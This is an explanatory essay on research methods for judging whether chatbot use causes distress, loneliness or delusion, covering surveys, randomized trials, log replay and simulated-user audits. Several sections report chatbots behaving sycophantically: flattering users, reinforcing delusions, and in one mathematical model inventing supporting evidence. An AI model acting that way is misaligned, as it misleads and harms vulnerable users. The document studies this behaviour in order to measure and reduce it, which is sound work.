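In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, using another language model to play the user for 20 turns in each test. They compared their results from early October 2025 with those from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench, whose creator had tested the same GPT-5 endpoint (the address through which software calls a model) in mid-August. On the same 14 opening prompts, the August model produced about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. In October, the model produced about ten times as much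 helpful behaviour as harmful behaviour.

Two teams ran these tests, so differences in set-up could explain part of the reversal. But GPT-4o's results were roughly the same on both dates, which makes a real change in GPT-5 the more likely explanation. A study that treated "GPT-5" as a single exposure from August to October would have averaged two nearly opposite patterns of behaviour.

A model's behaviour can also depend on how people access it. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour when they called GPT-4o through its API endpoint as when they used the ChatGPT website, although OpenAI's documentation presents the endpoint as a way to evaluate the website's model. An outsider who tests a model through an endpoint may therefore be measuring behaviour that ordinary users never encountered.

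For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to score the same 40 presidential actions and 15 possible reforms twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. Mistral's chatbot changed abruptly on 27 September. Its average comment on a presidential action grew from 31 characters to 90, and its average confidence in its scores for those actions fell from 4.1 to 2.9 out of 5.

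At first, the only visible sign of the change was that "incognito mode" had become "Temporary chat". A separate "Think" option disappeared the next day. Mistral's release notes described moving accounts to a new product in phases from 14 September, but the company did not state which model the product used. Because users switched on different days, an analyst who treated 14 September as the switch date for everyone would have misclassified many people's exposure, including that of Vasilyev's account for almost two weeks.

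Vasilyev also found shifts with no documented cause. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 reported a later training cutoff than usual and wrote comments about 16% longer. On five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, the older Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral scores, then returned to normal. He chose those five days after seeing the data, but most of the differences remained significant when he compared all the days before the release with all the days after it.

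Hidden changes also complicate the shifted-date check. A jump on a date with no known release could be noise or the effect of an unannounced update. Developers can avoid this ambiguity by recording the exact model and settings behind each reply. Outsiders can send the same prompts every day to detect such updates, as Vasilyev did, but questions about presidents might not reveal a change in how a chatbot talks to lonely users.

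## Does chatbot use cause distress, or distress chatbot use?

Researchers have studied this question using one-off surveys, repeated surveys, randomized trials and Reddit posts, which makes it a good case for comparing designs. The studies also define use and distress differently. Some count any use of AI, including for work, while others count only companionship. Some measure depression and others loneliness, and one can change without the other.

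### A single survey

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey of 20,847 people from April and May 2025. The survey was cross-sectional, meaning it measured each person once. It measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about the previous two weeks. Scores range from 0 to 27, and 10 or more indicates at least moderate depression.

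Of the people who used AI at least daily, 32% scored 10 or more, compared with 26% of everyone else. Daily users had 29% higher odds of at least moderate depression (95% CI 15% to 46%). After adjustment for age, gender, education, income, race and type of area, people who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. We might expect the second difference to be larger if more use did more harm, but the confidence intervals overlap too much to tell which is larger.

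Two other results narrow the explanations slightly. Adjusting for social media use made no difference, so the association doesn't just reflect how much time people spend online. Depression scores were also associated with personal use of AI but not with use for work or school. That would make sense if confiding in a chatbot made people feel worse, but also if people who felt bad confided in chatbots, since depression gives people no extra reason to use AI for work or school. Perlis and colleagues say their results are equally consistent with either causal direction, or with neither, and that they can't exclude confounders such as existing psychiatric diagnoses.

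### An emulated trial

The same eight researchers then tried to get closer to an experiment by using target trial emulation. In this method, researchers write down the randomized trial they would like to run, including who could join, what each group would do, when follow-up would start and what they would measure. They then analyse existing data as if the data came from that trial. Because people choose their own groups, the researchers have to adjust for differences between the groups. The main benefit is that the groups depend only on what people did at the start. This avoids a problem in the Bing Copilot study, which classified people as heavy users based on what they did later.

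*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) used three survey waves from June 2024 to January 2025 to compare people who used AI at least several times a week with everyone else. Frequent users' PHQ-9 scores changed by 0.18 points less than other people's (95% confidence interval −0.94 to 0.59). The researchers, quoted in HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*, suggest that confounding may explain the earlier cross-sectional findings.

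If we accept the method's assumptions, the result rules out an average increase of more than about 0.6 points, which is small on a 27-point scale. This could be consistent with the gap of about one point in the cross-sectional survey, because that gap was for daily users, while the emulated trial counted anyone who used AI at least several times a week. In the survey, 46% of that broader group did not use AI daily. If daily use raises scores by about a point, less frequent use has no effect, and the trial had the same mix of users, the average effect in the trial would be about 0.5 points, which is inside the confidence interval.

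Measuring change among people who already use AI can also miss an effect. Suppose starting to use a chatbot raises someone's score by one point within a month, and the score then stays there. A person who has already used one for a year will show no further change, so an analysis of changes will find no effect. The frequent users presumably included many such people, since the study grouped them by how often they used AI at baseline. A trial of new users, or one that asked existing users to stop, wouldn't have this problem.

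Most participants also dropped out. Of the 19,099 people assessed at baseline, 3,109 (16.3%) returned. A return rate this low makes a large bias possible, though it doesn't bias the comparison by itself. Suppose 30% of frequent users and 25% of other people are depressed at follow-up, and AI use causes the whole difference. If 16% of everyone else returns but only 12.4% of depressed frequent users do, then 25% of the respondents in both groups will be depressed, and the survey will show no effect. Weighting can correct for differences that the baseline survey measured, but not for depression that developed later and kept people from answering. Dropout could equally make the effect look larger than it is.

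An average can also hide severe harm to a few people. If use raised the scores of one frequent user in twenty by 10 points and affected nobody else, the average for frequent users would rise by only 0.5 points. The researchers looked for such groups with causal forests, a method that repeatedly splits people by their measured characteristics to find groups with different effects. They found no significant variation in the effect (p = 0.81). But if frequent users returned at the same rate as everyone else, there were only about 470 of them at follow-up, and one in twenty would be about 23 people. A causal forest would be unlikely to find so few unless they had something obvious in common. Perlis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out large effects in a very small group.

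### Following people for a year

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) looked for effects in both directions. They surveyed 2,149 adults in four English-speaking countries up to four times, four months apart, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). In each wave, 26% to 30% of respondents used chatbots socially, such as for companionship or advice on life decisions.

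A common way to analyse such data is a cross-lagged model, which predicts each variable from the earlier values of both. With L for loneliness and U for use,

$$L_t = a\,L_{t-1} + b\,U_{t-1} + e_t, \qquad U_t = c\,U_{t-1} + d\,L_{t-1} + u_t$$

The coefficient b describes the path from use to loneliness, and d describes the path from loneliness to use. The reasoning comes from the economist Clive Granger. Chatbot use "Granger-causes" loneliness if past use and past loneliness together predict loneliness better than past loneliness alone. This improvement in prediction supports a causal conclusion only if nothing else explains it.

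Folk and Dunn got different results from two measures. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, isolation and chatbot use each predicted more of the other four months later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still used chatbots more later, but chatbot use no longer predicted a loss of connection. They describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

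A stable difference between people could produce both paths without any effect in either direction. Suppose each person has a fixed tendency T with variance 1, and in every wave loneliness and use each equal T plus independent noise, also with variance 1. Regressing later loneliness on earlier loneliness and earlier use then gives a coefficient of 1/3 for each. Earlier loneliness measures T imperfectly, so earlier use adds information about T. Regressing later use on the same two variables gives the same coefficients, so b and d are both 1/3 although the true effects are zero.

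Suppose a better questionnaire cuts the noise variance in the loneliness score to 1/4. Earlier loneliness then measures T much more accurately, so earlier use adds less to the prediction of later loneliness. The false path from use to loneliness (b) falls to 1/6, while the false path from loneliness to use (d) rises to 2/3. This resembles what Folk and Dunn found when they moved from a single question to a more stable measure. A basic cross-lagged model could therefore produce this pattern even if neither variable affected the other, though this doesn't show that Folk and Dunn's results are false.

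Analysts can reduce this problem by comparing each person with their own baseline, asking whether people who used a chatbot more than they usually do were later lonelier than they usually are. This removes the effect of stable differences between people, but not of unmeasured changes in their lives. Someone who loses a job in February might start talking to a chatbot in March and become isolated by June. Folk and Dunn checked several events of this kind, including moves, breakups, new relationships and becoming a parent. None preceded an increase in chatbot use, though breakups did precede a loss of social connection. This is mild evidence against the explanation that such events drive both chatbot use and loneliness, although the list leaves out slower changes such as worsening health.

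Each survey also covered the previous four months as a whole. If a bad day leads someone to use a chatbot that evening, both appear in the same wave, with no record of which came first.

### Trials that assign a chatbot

Random assignment controls for both stable differences and hidden changes, but only for what researchers assign. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They found no significant effects of the conditions on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse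 outcomes on all four measures.

That second finding is observational, even though it comes from a randomized trial, because the researchers didn't assign how long each person talked to the chatbot. People who talked longer may have differed from the others in other ways. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start, but someone who became lonelier during the second week, for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, might have talked to it more in the third.

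An earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, shows how an analysis can lose the benefit of random assignment. It reported that, after adjusting for daily minutes of use, people assigned to a voice were significantly less lonely than those assigned to text. But the assigned condition affected how long people talked, from an average of 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the expressive voice. If becoming lonely also makes people talk for longer, minutes are a collider, like heavy use in the earlier example of a randomly assigned model version. Adjusting for them can then make voice look protective when it has no effect. The revised paper's null result for the conditions is more believable.

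We can't tell from the trial whether using a chatbot affects people at all, because everyone in it used one. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games as a control, for at least 10 minutes a day over three weeks. They found no significant difference in loneliness or social health. The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

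This null result does not rule out a small effect. Of the 155 people who finished, 78 had used Replika. By the standard formula, a trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

The trial also gives a reason to distrust people's own accounts of how a chatbot affects them. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported that it had helped their relationships more, but they scored no better or worse than the others on a separate scale of social health. When users say in a survey that a chatbot has improved their lives, their answers may therefore reflect their view of the chatbot more than any actual change.

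### A trial that takes the chatbot away

A trial can randomly assign some daily AI users to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users and paid them to give up AI assistants for 14 days or, in the control group, one day. The control group's one-day break made it harder for participants to guess what the study was about. A browser extension blocked AI sites and checked accounts for use on other devices. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of participants.

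Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the control group (p = 0.028). That group also saw more people in person and reported more social support. There was no significant effect on emotional state or broader well-being.

The experiment reported in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) is the best evidence so far that ordinary AI use makes people lonelier, but it is not strong. The loneliness result would narrowly miss significance after a standard correction for the study's two main hypotheses, which concerned loneliness and emotional state. The researchers sized the study to detect effects of 0.30 standard deviations, three times what they found. Their main analysis also departed from their registered plan, although the planned analysis gave similar estimates. Participants knew whether they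 had given up AI for two weeks, which may have affected how they answered questions about their social lives. On the other hand, about 19% of the two-week group broke the rules at some point, which would normally make the estimate too small.

Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness had grown to 0.16 standard deviations, which is hard to interpret. If AI use causes loneliness, we would expect the benefit to fade as people return to their old habits. The two-week group said they were still using AI less, but the usage records some participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups. Perhaps the two-week group kept up the social contact they had started during the break. Differences in who responded may also have contributed, since 76% of the two-week group completed the follow-up, compared with 66% of the control group.

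Zhao and colleagues then asked why loneliness fell. People who spent more time socialising after one week were less lonely at the end, and in a statistical analysis, socialising accounted for part of the effect. This step of the argument is observational because, as with minutes in Fang and colleagues' trial, nobody randomly assigned the time people spent socialising. Feeling less lonely might itself lead people to go out more.

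### Average users and vulnerable users

Studies with different designs found broadly similar average effects on mood. The emulated trial found no detectable effect of frequent use on depression, and Zhao and colleagues found no detectable effect of stopping on emotional state. In most of these studies, people who choose to use chatbots heavily report more distress, but random assignment has produced small effects or none. This suggests that differences in who chooses heavy use explain much of the association, though probably not all of it, since loneliness fell after people gave up AI.

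The evidence that loneliness leads people to use chatbots is also fairly consistent. Folk and Dunn found this pattern with both of their measures. But no one has tested it by randomly assigning some people to an intervention that reduces loneliness and then measuring their chatbot use.

None of the trials covers the users people worry about most. In Fang and colleagues' trial, 72% of participants had never used a companion chatbot, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day. Guingrich and Graziano assigned Replika to people who had not sought it out. Someone who seeks out a companion chatbot after a bereavement and talks to it for hours every night could respond very differently.

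Observational studies do include such people. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a *Nature Human Behaviour* study of 1,131 Character.AI users. At first, more intense use appeared to go with higher well-being. But among people with few friends or relatives to confide in, intense use went with lower well-being, especially if they used the service mainly for companionship. People who disclosed more sensitive information also had lower well-being.

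Looking only at the average would have hidden this pattern, but the pattern doesn't establish whether chatbot use causes distress or distress causes chatbot use. Someone with few friends and low well-being has a reason to use a companion chatbot intensely and more painful things to tell it. Users' motives are also hard to measure. Fewer than 12% named companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot, but just over half described their chatbots with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

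Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that use did not directly predict loneliness, while neuroticism, the size of people's social networks and problematic use did. Use could still affect loneliness indirectly. If heavy use becomes compulsive and compulsive use makes people lonely, a model that includes problematic use will show little effect of use itself. Including network size could hide an effect in the same way if chatbot use shrinks people's social networks.

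Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes an attempt to estimate Replika's causal effect from Reddit posts. The researchers compared the language of nearly 2,000 users in the year before and the year after they first mentioned using the app. They then compared the change with changes in similar people's language, which removes the effect of stable differences between the groups. Replika users' posts came to contain more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of the comparison groups.

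The design requires that the two groups would have changed in the same way without Replika, and the researchers' interviews make that doubtful. Participants often said they had turned to companions during loneliness, grief or a breakup. A breakup can lead someone both to install Replika and to write sadder posts for months, and the people they are compared with, whose earlier posts were similar, may not have had a breakup. People might also just write more openly about loneliness after joining discussions about companion apps. The study is good evidence that distress rises around the time people start using Replika, but much weaker evidence that Replika causes the rise.

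### Compared with what?

The studies also disagree because they compare chatbots with different things. People who don't use a chatbot can spend the time in many ways, and the chatbot's measured effect depends on which one it is compared with. Suppose that an hour a day with a chatbot lowers someone's loneliness score by 1 point, watching videos doesn't change it, and calling a friend lowers it by 3. The chatbot then reduces loneliness by 1 point compared with watching videos and increases it by 2 compared with calling a friend. In the earlier notation, do(no chatbot) is ambiguous until we specify what replaces the chatbot.

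Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, illustrates this with experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, who compared short conversations with GPT models to several alternatives. In a longer trial, described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), researchers assigned 296 first-semester university students to text a supportive chatbot, text a randomly chosen fellow student or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. The table lists these results alongside those of the other trials.

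| Trial | Alternative to the chatbot | Loneliness with the chatbot, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, 15 minutes | Watching YouTube, or sitting with one's thoughts | Lower |
| De Freitas and colleagues, 15 minutes | Talking to an anonymous stranger online | About the same |
| De Freitas and colleagues, another experiment | Journaling | Lower |
| UBC, two weeks | Journaling | No better |
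| UBC, two weeks | Texting a fellow student | Higher |
| Guingrich and Graziano, three weeks | Word games | No significant difference |
| Zhao and colleagues, two weeks | Whatever people did without AI | Slightly higher |

These comparisons differ in more than the alternative to the chatbot. The two with journaling disagree, perhaps because a brief conversation gives relief that daily use doesn't sustain, or because the chatbots or the journaling tasks differed. But in general, chatbots look better when compared with solitary alternatives than with ones that involve other people.

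The same issue affects trials of chatbots built for therapy. Tappin discusses a trial of Therabot in which users' symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders improved more over four weeks than those of people on a waiting list. Waiting for treatment can make people feel worse, which may explain part of the apparent benefit.

Tappin argues that researchers who want to know how chatbots affect people in practice should compare chatbot use with whatever people would otherwise have been doing. Zhao and colleagues' trial comes closest, because participants filled the time as they liked. In the two-week group, about 42% of responses to a question about changes in social interactions described an improvement, and about the same share described little or no change. About 8% mentioned turning to other people for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI. Even this comparison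 may not hold for long because, as Tappin points out, once everyone has a chatbot, friends may be less available because they are using chatbots too.

What people would do instead of using a chatbot also differs from person to person. Someone with many friends might give up an evening with them to talk to a chatbot, while someone with none might give up an evening alone. By this reasoning, isolated people should benefit most from chatbots, but among Character.AI users they were the ones whose heavy use was associated with lower well-being. Chatbots may be worse for isolated people than this reasoning suggests, or the unhappiest isolated people may use chatbots the most. A trial that randomly assigned some isolated users of companion chatbots to stop could distinguish between these explanations, although it would need safeguards for anyone who relied on the chatbot for support.

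## Adding randomization and replay to usage logs

Suppose half of a company's users are easy-going and half are strict. Easy-going users rate model A 0.8 out of 1 on average, strict users rate it 0.5, and both groups rate model B 0.1 higher. Users choose their own model, and 80% of easy-going users choose A, compared with 20% of strict users.

| | Easy-going users | Strict users | Average in the log | Average if assigned at random |
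|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Model B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Four-fifths of A's ratings in the log come from easy-going users, so A averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74. Most of B's ratings come from strict users, so B averages 0.66. The worse model therefore has the higher average, and more ratings collected this way would not change that. By contrast, if the ratings are thumbs up or down, randomly assigning about 330 users to each model gives an 80% chance of detecting the true difference.

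### Scoring replayed answers

Experiments that override users' choices are disruptive, so companies keep them small. Jin and Syrgkanis ask what a small experiment can achieve when a company also has a large log and can use replay. Replay means running a model again on a stored context to see what it would have answered.

Their causal graph has five variables: the context X (the prompt and anything else the model receives), the user's hidden state U, the chosen model A, its answer M, and an outcome Y, such as a rating between 0 and 1. The hidden state affects both the choice of model and the rating. In the graph, the model affects the rating only through its answer, not through its name or speed.

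Replay shows what each model would have answered, and the experiment shows how people rate those answers when they haven't chosen the model themselves. Let r*(x, m) be the average rating that answer m to context x receives in the experiment. The average rating that model a would receive in context x is then

$$q(x,a) = \mathbb{E}[r^*(x,M)]$$

where replaying model a on context x supplies the answers M. Averaging q over contexts gives the model's overall value.

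Suppose every answer is either short or long, and users in the experiment rate short answers 0.6 and long ones 0.8 on average. In replay, A gives a long answer 25% of the time and B 75%. The formula gives 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.65 for A and 0.75 for B, which match the averages under random assignment.

The result needs five assumptions:

| Assumption | A possible violation |
|---|---|
| The experiment assigns models at random | Users can switch back to their favourite model |
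| Replay gives the same mix of answers as real use, and the experiment includes such answers | The live product adds a hidden prompt that the replay lacks |
| A user would rate an answer the same way in the log, in the experiment and after a change of model | People rate more carefully when they know they are in a test |
| Given the context and the model, the user's hidden state does not affect the answer | The chatbot remembers earlier chats that the stored context leaves out |
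| The experiment's contexts represent the ones the company cares about | The experiment covers only programming questions |

The proof has four steps:

1. In the experiment, hidden state affects neither which model a user gets nor what that model answers. The users who receive a particular answer are therefore a fair sample of everyone who might ask that question, and r* is free of selection bias.
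2. People would rate the answer in the same way if the company gave everyone model a, so r* still applies after that change.
3. Replay shows how often model a would give each answer. Averaging r* over those answers gives q(x, a).
4. Averaging q over the experiment's contexts gives the model's overall value.

None of these steps uses the log, and replay alone can't remove the log's bias. In the example, the logged ratings are 0.645 for short answers and 0.755 for long ones, because easy-going users mostly chose A and so received more of the short answers. If the analyst used these ratings, the estimates for the two models would be 0.67 and 0.73, which are in the right order but show only about half the true gap.

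The theorem covers only models that were in the experiment, and random assignment already identifies their average ratings without replay. In practice, replay makes better use of scarce ratings, since a rating of one model's answer is also informative about similar answers from other models. The same steps seem to work for a model that was not in the experiment if its answers resemble ones people have rated, which would be more useful to a company deciding what to release. But two long answers are almost never identical, so the analyst has to predict ratings from the text, and errors in those predictions can reintroduce bias.

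### What the log adds

The log can make the estimates more precise, although it isn't needed for identification. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of using it. In their main test, 20 systems summarised 48 news articles, and a language model scored the summaries for four types of simulated reader. Each method recommended a system for held-out articles. A method's regret is how much worse its recommended system was than the best system. The table gives each method's average regret above that of the best method, across 48 settings.

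| Method | Use of the log | Excess regret |
|---|---|---|
| CVCI | Pools logged and experimental ratings, using the experiment to choose the weights | 4.8% |
| OBS-Only | Uses only the log | 7.9% |
| Grounded | Predicts ratings from the log, then corrects them with the experiment | 7.9% |
| EXP-Only | None | 8.8% |
| CVCI-Residual | Predicts ratings from the log, then fits the errors on pooled data | 24.0% |
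| Representation-EXP | Uses the log only to condense the text into a few features | 77.6% |

The example of short and long answers suggests why the method that ignores the experiment did so well. The log's biased ratings still put the two models in the right order once the analyst applied them to replayed answers. Regret penalises only a wrong choice of model, so it can be low even when the estimated difference between models is badly wrong.

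Experimental ratings are most valuable when there are more than a few. With 2,000 logged ratings and 20 experimental ones, EXP-Only had a regret of 0.0170, against 0.0128 for the best method that used the log. With 200 experimental ratings, EXP-Only had slightly lower regret, at 0.0121 against 0.0128. However, these differences may be mostly noise. EXP-Only ignores the log, so the log's size should not affect its regret, but with 20 experimental ratings its regret was 0.0170 in the runs with 2,000 logged ratings and 0.0140 in those with 20,000.

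The ranking changed again in a test on software repairs. Representation-EXP was among the best methods when the score was based on features such as a small, focused change, but it did much worse than the log-based methods when the score was based on whether the repair worked. Jin and Syrgkanis conclude that no method is best everywhere and that companies should confirm a choice with a live randomized test. They created both the logs and the experiments by resampling stored scores, so nobody has yet tried these methods on a real log with self-selected users.

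### Why long conversations are different

The theorem covers a single answer from a model with no memory. In a conversation, a user's second message depends on their hidden state and on the model's first answer, and the model's second answer depends on that message. The user's hidden state therefore affects the model's second answer, which violates one of the theorem's assumptions. Replaying model B on someone's conversation with model A can produce B's next reply, but not the conversation that person would have had with B.

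An analyst could treat the whole conversation so far as the context. The theorem may then hold for the next reply, but it identifies only that reply's effect, given everything before it. If a chatbot had encouraged a delusion for 50 turns, an estimate for its 51st reply would leave out the effect of the first 50.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed chat logs in which people expressed delusions, such as a belief that they had made the chatbot sentient, and suggests that influence runs both ways. A statistical model in which users and chatbots affected each other's delusional statements fitted much better than one that left out the chatbots' effect on users (χ² = 2,988 with 3 degrees of freedom), so chatbots' messages help to predict what users write later. As with the repeated surveys on loneliness, this doesn't prove that the messages affect what users write.

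### A model's random choices as small experiments

Chatbots usually generate replies by random sampling, so the same prompt can produce a flattering reply on one run and a plain one on the next. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) proposes treating each reply as a "micro experiment" on one person. This provides far more experiments than release dates, which offer a few natural experiments a year.

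An ordinary log isn't enough to use this randomness. Suppose 1,000 people have one chat each. Half of them are lonely, and the chatbot flatters lonely users in 80% of chats and everyone else in 20%. Flattery has no effect on distress. After the chat, 30% of lonely users and 10% of the others are distressed, whether or not the chatbot flattered them. A simple comparison would still find distress in 26% of flattered users and 14% of the rest.

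Now suppose the company also draws a second reply to each prompt and stores it without showing it to anyone.

| Reply shown | Reply not shown | Lonely users | Other users | Distressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | Flattering | 320 | 20 | 29% |
| Flattering | Plain | 80 | 80 | 20% |
| Plain | Flattering | 80 | 80 | 20% |
| Plain | Plain | 20 | 320 | 11% |

The two middle rows give a fair comparison. For a lonely user, the chance of a flattering reply and then a plain one is 0.8 × 0.2, the same as the chance of the opposite order. The two orders are also equally likely for everyone else, so both rows contain the same mix of people, and the estimated effect is correctly zero. The analyst doesn't need to know who is lonely, or even that loneliness matters. The analyst drops the other two rows because the user would have seen the same kind of reply either way.

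The table also allows a check for selection. Among users who saw a flattering reply, 29% were distressed if the unseen reply was also flattering, compared with 20% if it was plain. An unseen reply can't cause distress, so this gap must come from differences between the users or their prompts.

Athey and colleagues say that a company must also log at least one item that the system could have shown but didn't, and the probability of that item relative to the one it showed. When a system picks between two fixed candidates, such as two rental listings, and is more likely to show one of them, the analyst needs the relative probability to give more weight to the less likely outcomes. Athey and colleagues suggest logging it for chatbots too, but this seems unnecessary if the unseen reply is an independent second draw. Either reply was then equally likely to be the one shown, and weighting by their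 probabilities would introduce a bias.

A company can generate the second reply later, for a sample of chats, if it has stored the full context and still has the same model version, prompt and sampling settings. Athey and colleagues describe a way to check that these match. If 70% of replays in a group of chats are flattering, about 70% of the replies that users in that group saw should be too. A mismatch would reveal the kind of unannounced update that outsiders have found in several chatbots.

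This method identifies the effect of showing the more flattering of two replies that the model might have given, including the effects of any other differences between them. If flattering replies are also longer, the estimate includes the effect of length. This combined effect is the right quantity for a company deciding whether to steer its model away from flattering replies, since length would probably change as well. A researcher who wants the effect of flattery alone can restrict the comparison to pairs of similar length, but then has to do the same for warmth, confidence and every other feature that might matter.

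Unlike Jin and Syrgkanis's theorem, this approach can work in the middle of a long conversation. The random draw at turn 10 is independent of the user's state, given everything the model had received by then, and the conversation can continue naturally afterwards. The method estimates the effect of that one draw on what follows, not the effect of months of flattery or of having no chatbot. The trials on loneliness come closer to addressing that last question.

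One reply probably has a small effect on anything as persistent as distress. Detecting a change from 20% to 21% would take about 25,000 users in each of the two middle rows. A large service has that many, but it would also have to ask them how they felt.

### Changing one message

Researchers can also create the variation by editing a conversation and regenerating what follows. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this to audit nine chatbots from 2025 or earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played users with one of five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or insecure attachment, and one of six aims, such as seeking validation. It also rated each chatbot reply for concerning behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10. The audit produced 810 conversations of up to 10 turns, and the ratings tended to rise as conversations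 went on.

In about 500 of these conversations, the researchers found the first reply that scored at least 7 and ran two tests:

- They rewrote the *user's* preceding message to be calmer and regenerated the chatbot's reply. It was less concerning than a reply regenerated from the original message.
- They rewrote the *chatbot's* concerning reply to be safer and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored 0.41 points lower than in a matched conversation that kept the original reply. The difference did not fade significantly.

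Each pair of conversations was identical up to the edit, so no hidden trait of the user can explain the differences. The audit is therefore good evidence that what a user writes affects how safely these chatbots reply, and that one bad reply makes later ones slightly worse. It is much weaker evidence about how users respond to chatbots, because the users were simulated. Weilnhammer and colleagues had 27 doctors rate the simulated messages for realism, and the average was 4.15 out of 5. But the doctors saw only single exchanges, and a message can sound realistic without showing how a real person with psychosis would respond to a calmer reply.

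The simulated users were also told to provoke safety failures, so the audit can't show how often such failures occur in ordinary use. The researchers reached the chatbots through API endpoints instead of the consumer products, which may behave differently, as the GPT-4o tests described earlier found. Both tests rated the chatbot's words and, because the users were simulated, couldn't measure whether anyone became more or less ill.

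### Simulated users built from Reddit posts

In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) based their simulated users on real Reddit users. They selected 1,166 who had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hallucinations, and compared them with 18,596 broadly similar users of forums about topics such as cooking and engineering. For each simulated user, GPT-5-nano read five of the person's posts and imitated their style through 34 turns of conversation with GPT-5 or one of two smaller models.

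A classifier scored how closely the language resembled posts from the first set of forums, on a scale from 0 to 1. In conversations with GPT-5, the score rose by 0.021 per turn for simulated users from those forums and fell by 0.013 per turn for the others. The two smaller models gave similar results.

This comparison varies the *user's* history, not the chatbot, so it can't show that the chatbot caused the rise. GPT-5-nano might drift further into a troubled character over 34 turns no matter who it was talking to. A better test would pair the same simulated users with a neutral partner that never validates anything.

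Shimgekar and colleagues ran one comparison that changed only the chatbot. When they gave GPT-5 the user's current score before each reply, the score fell by 0.019 per turn instead of rising. This is better evidence that the chatbot's replies affect the simulated user's language. However, the classifier learned from labels showing which forum each post came from, so it may partly measure topic. A chatbot that steers the conversation towards sleep or daily routines could lower the score without changing what anyone believes. The researchers describe the simulations as stress tests and say their results are not clinical claims.

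### A mathematical model of delusional spiralling

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) replace the simulated person with an equation. A user is unsure about a false claim, such as "vaccines are dangerous", and starts out giving it a probability of 50%. Each round of conversation then has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief.
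2. The chatbot looks up two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. With probability π, the chatbot is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just stated, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise, it reports one of the two pieces of evidence at random.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

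If p is the user's current belief in the false claim, the chance that the next message supports it is

$$\pi p + 0.4\,(1 - \pi)$$

With an impartial chatbot (π = 0), the chance that a message supports the false claim is always 40%, so the evidence gradually pulls the user towards the truth. If the chatbot is sycophantic half the time, that chance exceeds 50% once p passes 60%, and each supporting message makes the user more likely to repeat the claim.

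Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user becomes 99% sure of the false claim within 100 rounds. Each message changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, so reaching 99% takes 12 more supporting messages than opposing ones. Under 1% of users reach it with an impartial chatbot, compared with half of users with a chatbot that is always sycophantic. In 10,000 simulated conversations, the rate of spirals was significantly higher even when the chatbot was sycophantic only 10% of the time (π = 0.1).

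The formula also implies a threshold of 1/6 for π, below which even a fully convinced user hears more evidence against the false claim than for it. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), which presents a later mathematical model, also finds a critical level above which sycophantic feedback strengthens a user's existing belief.

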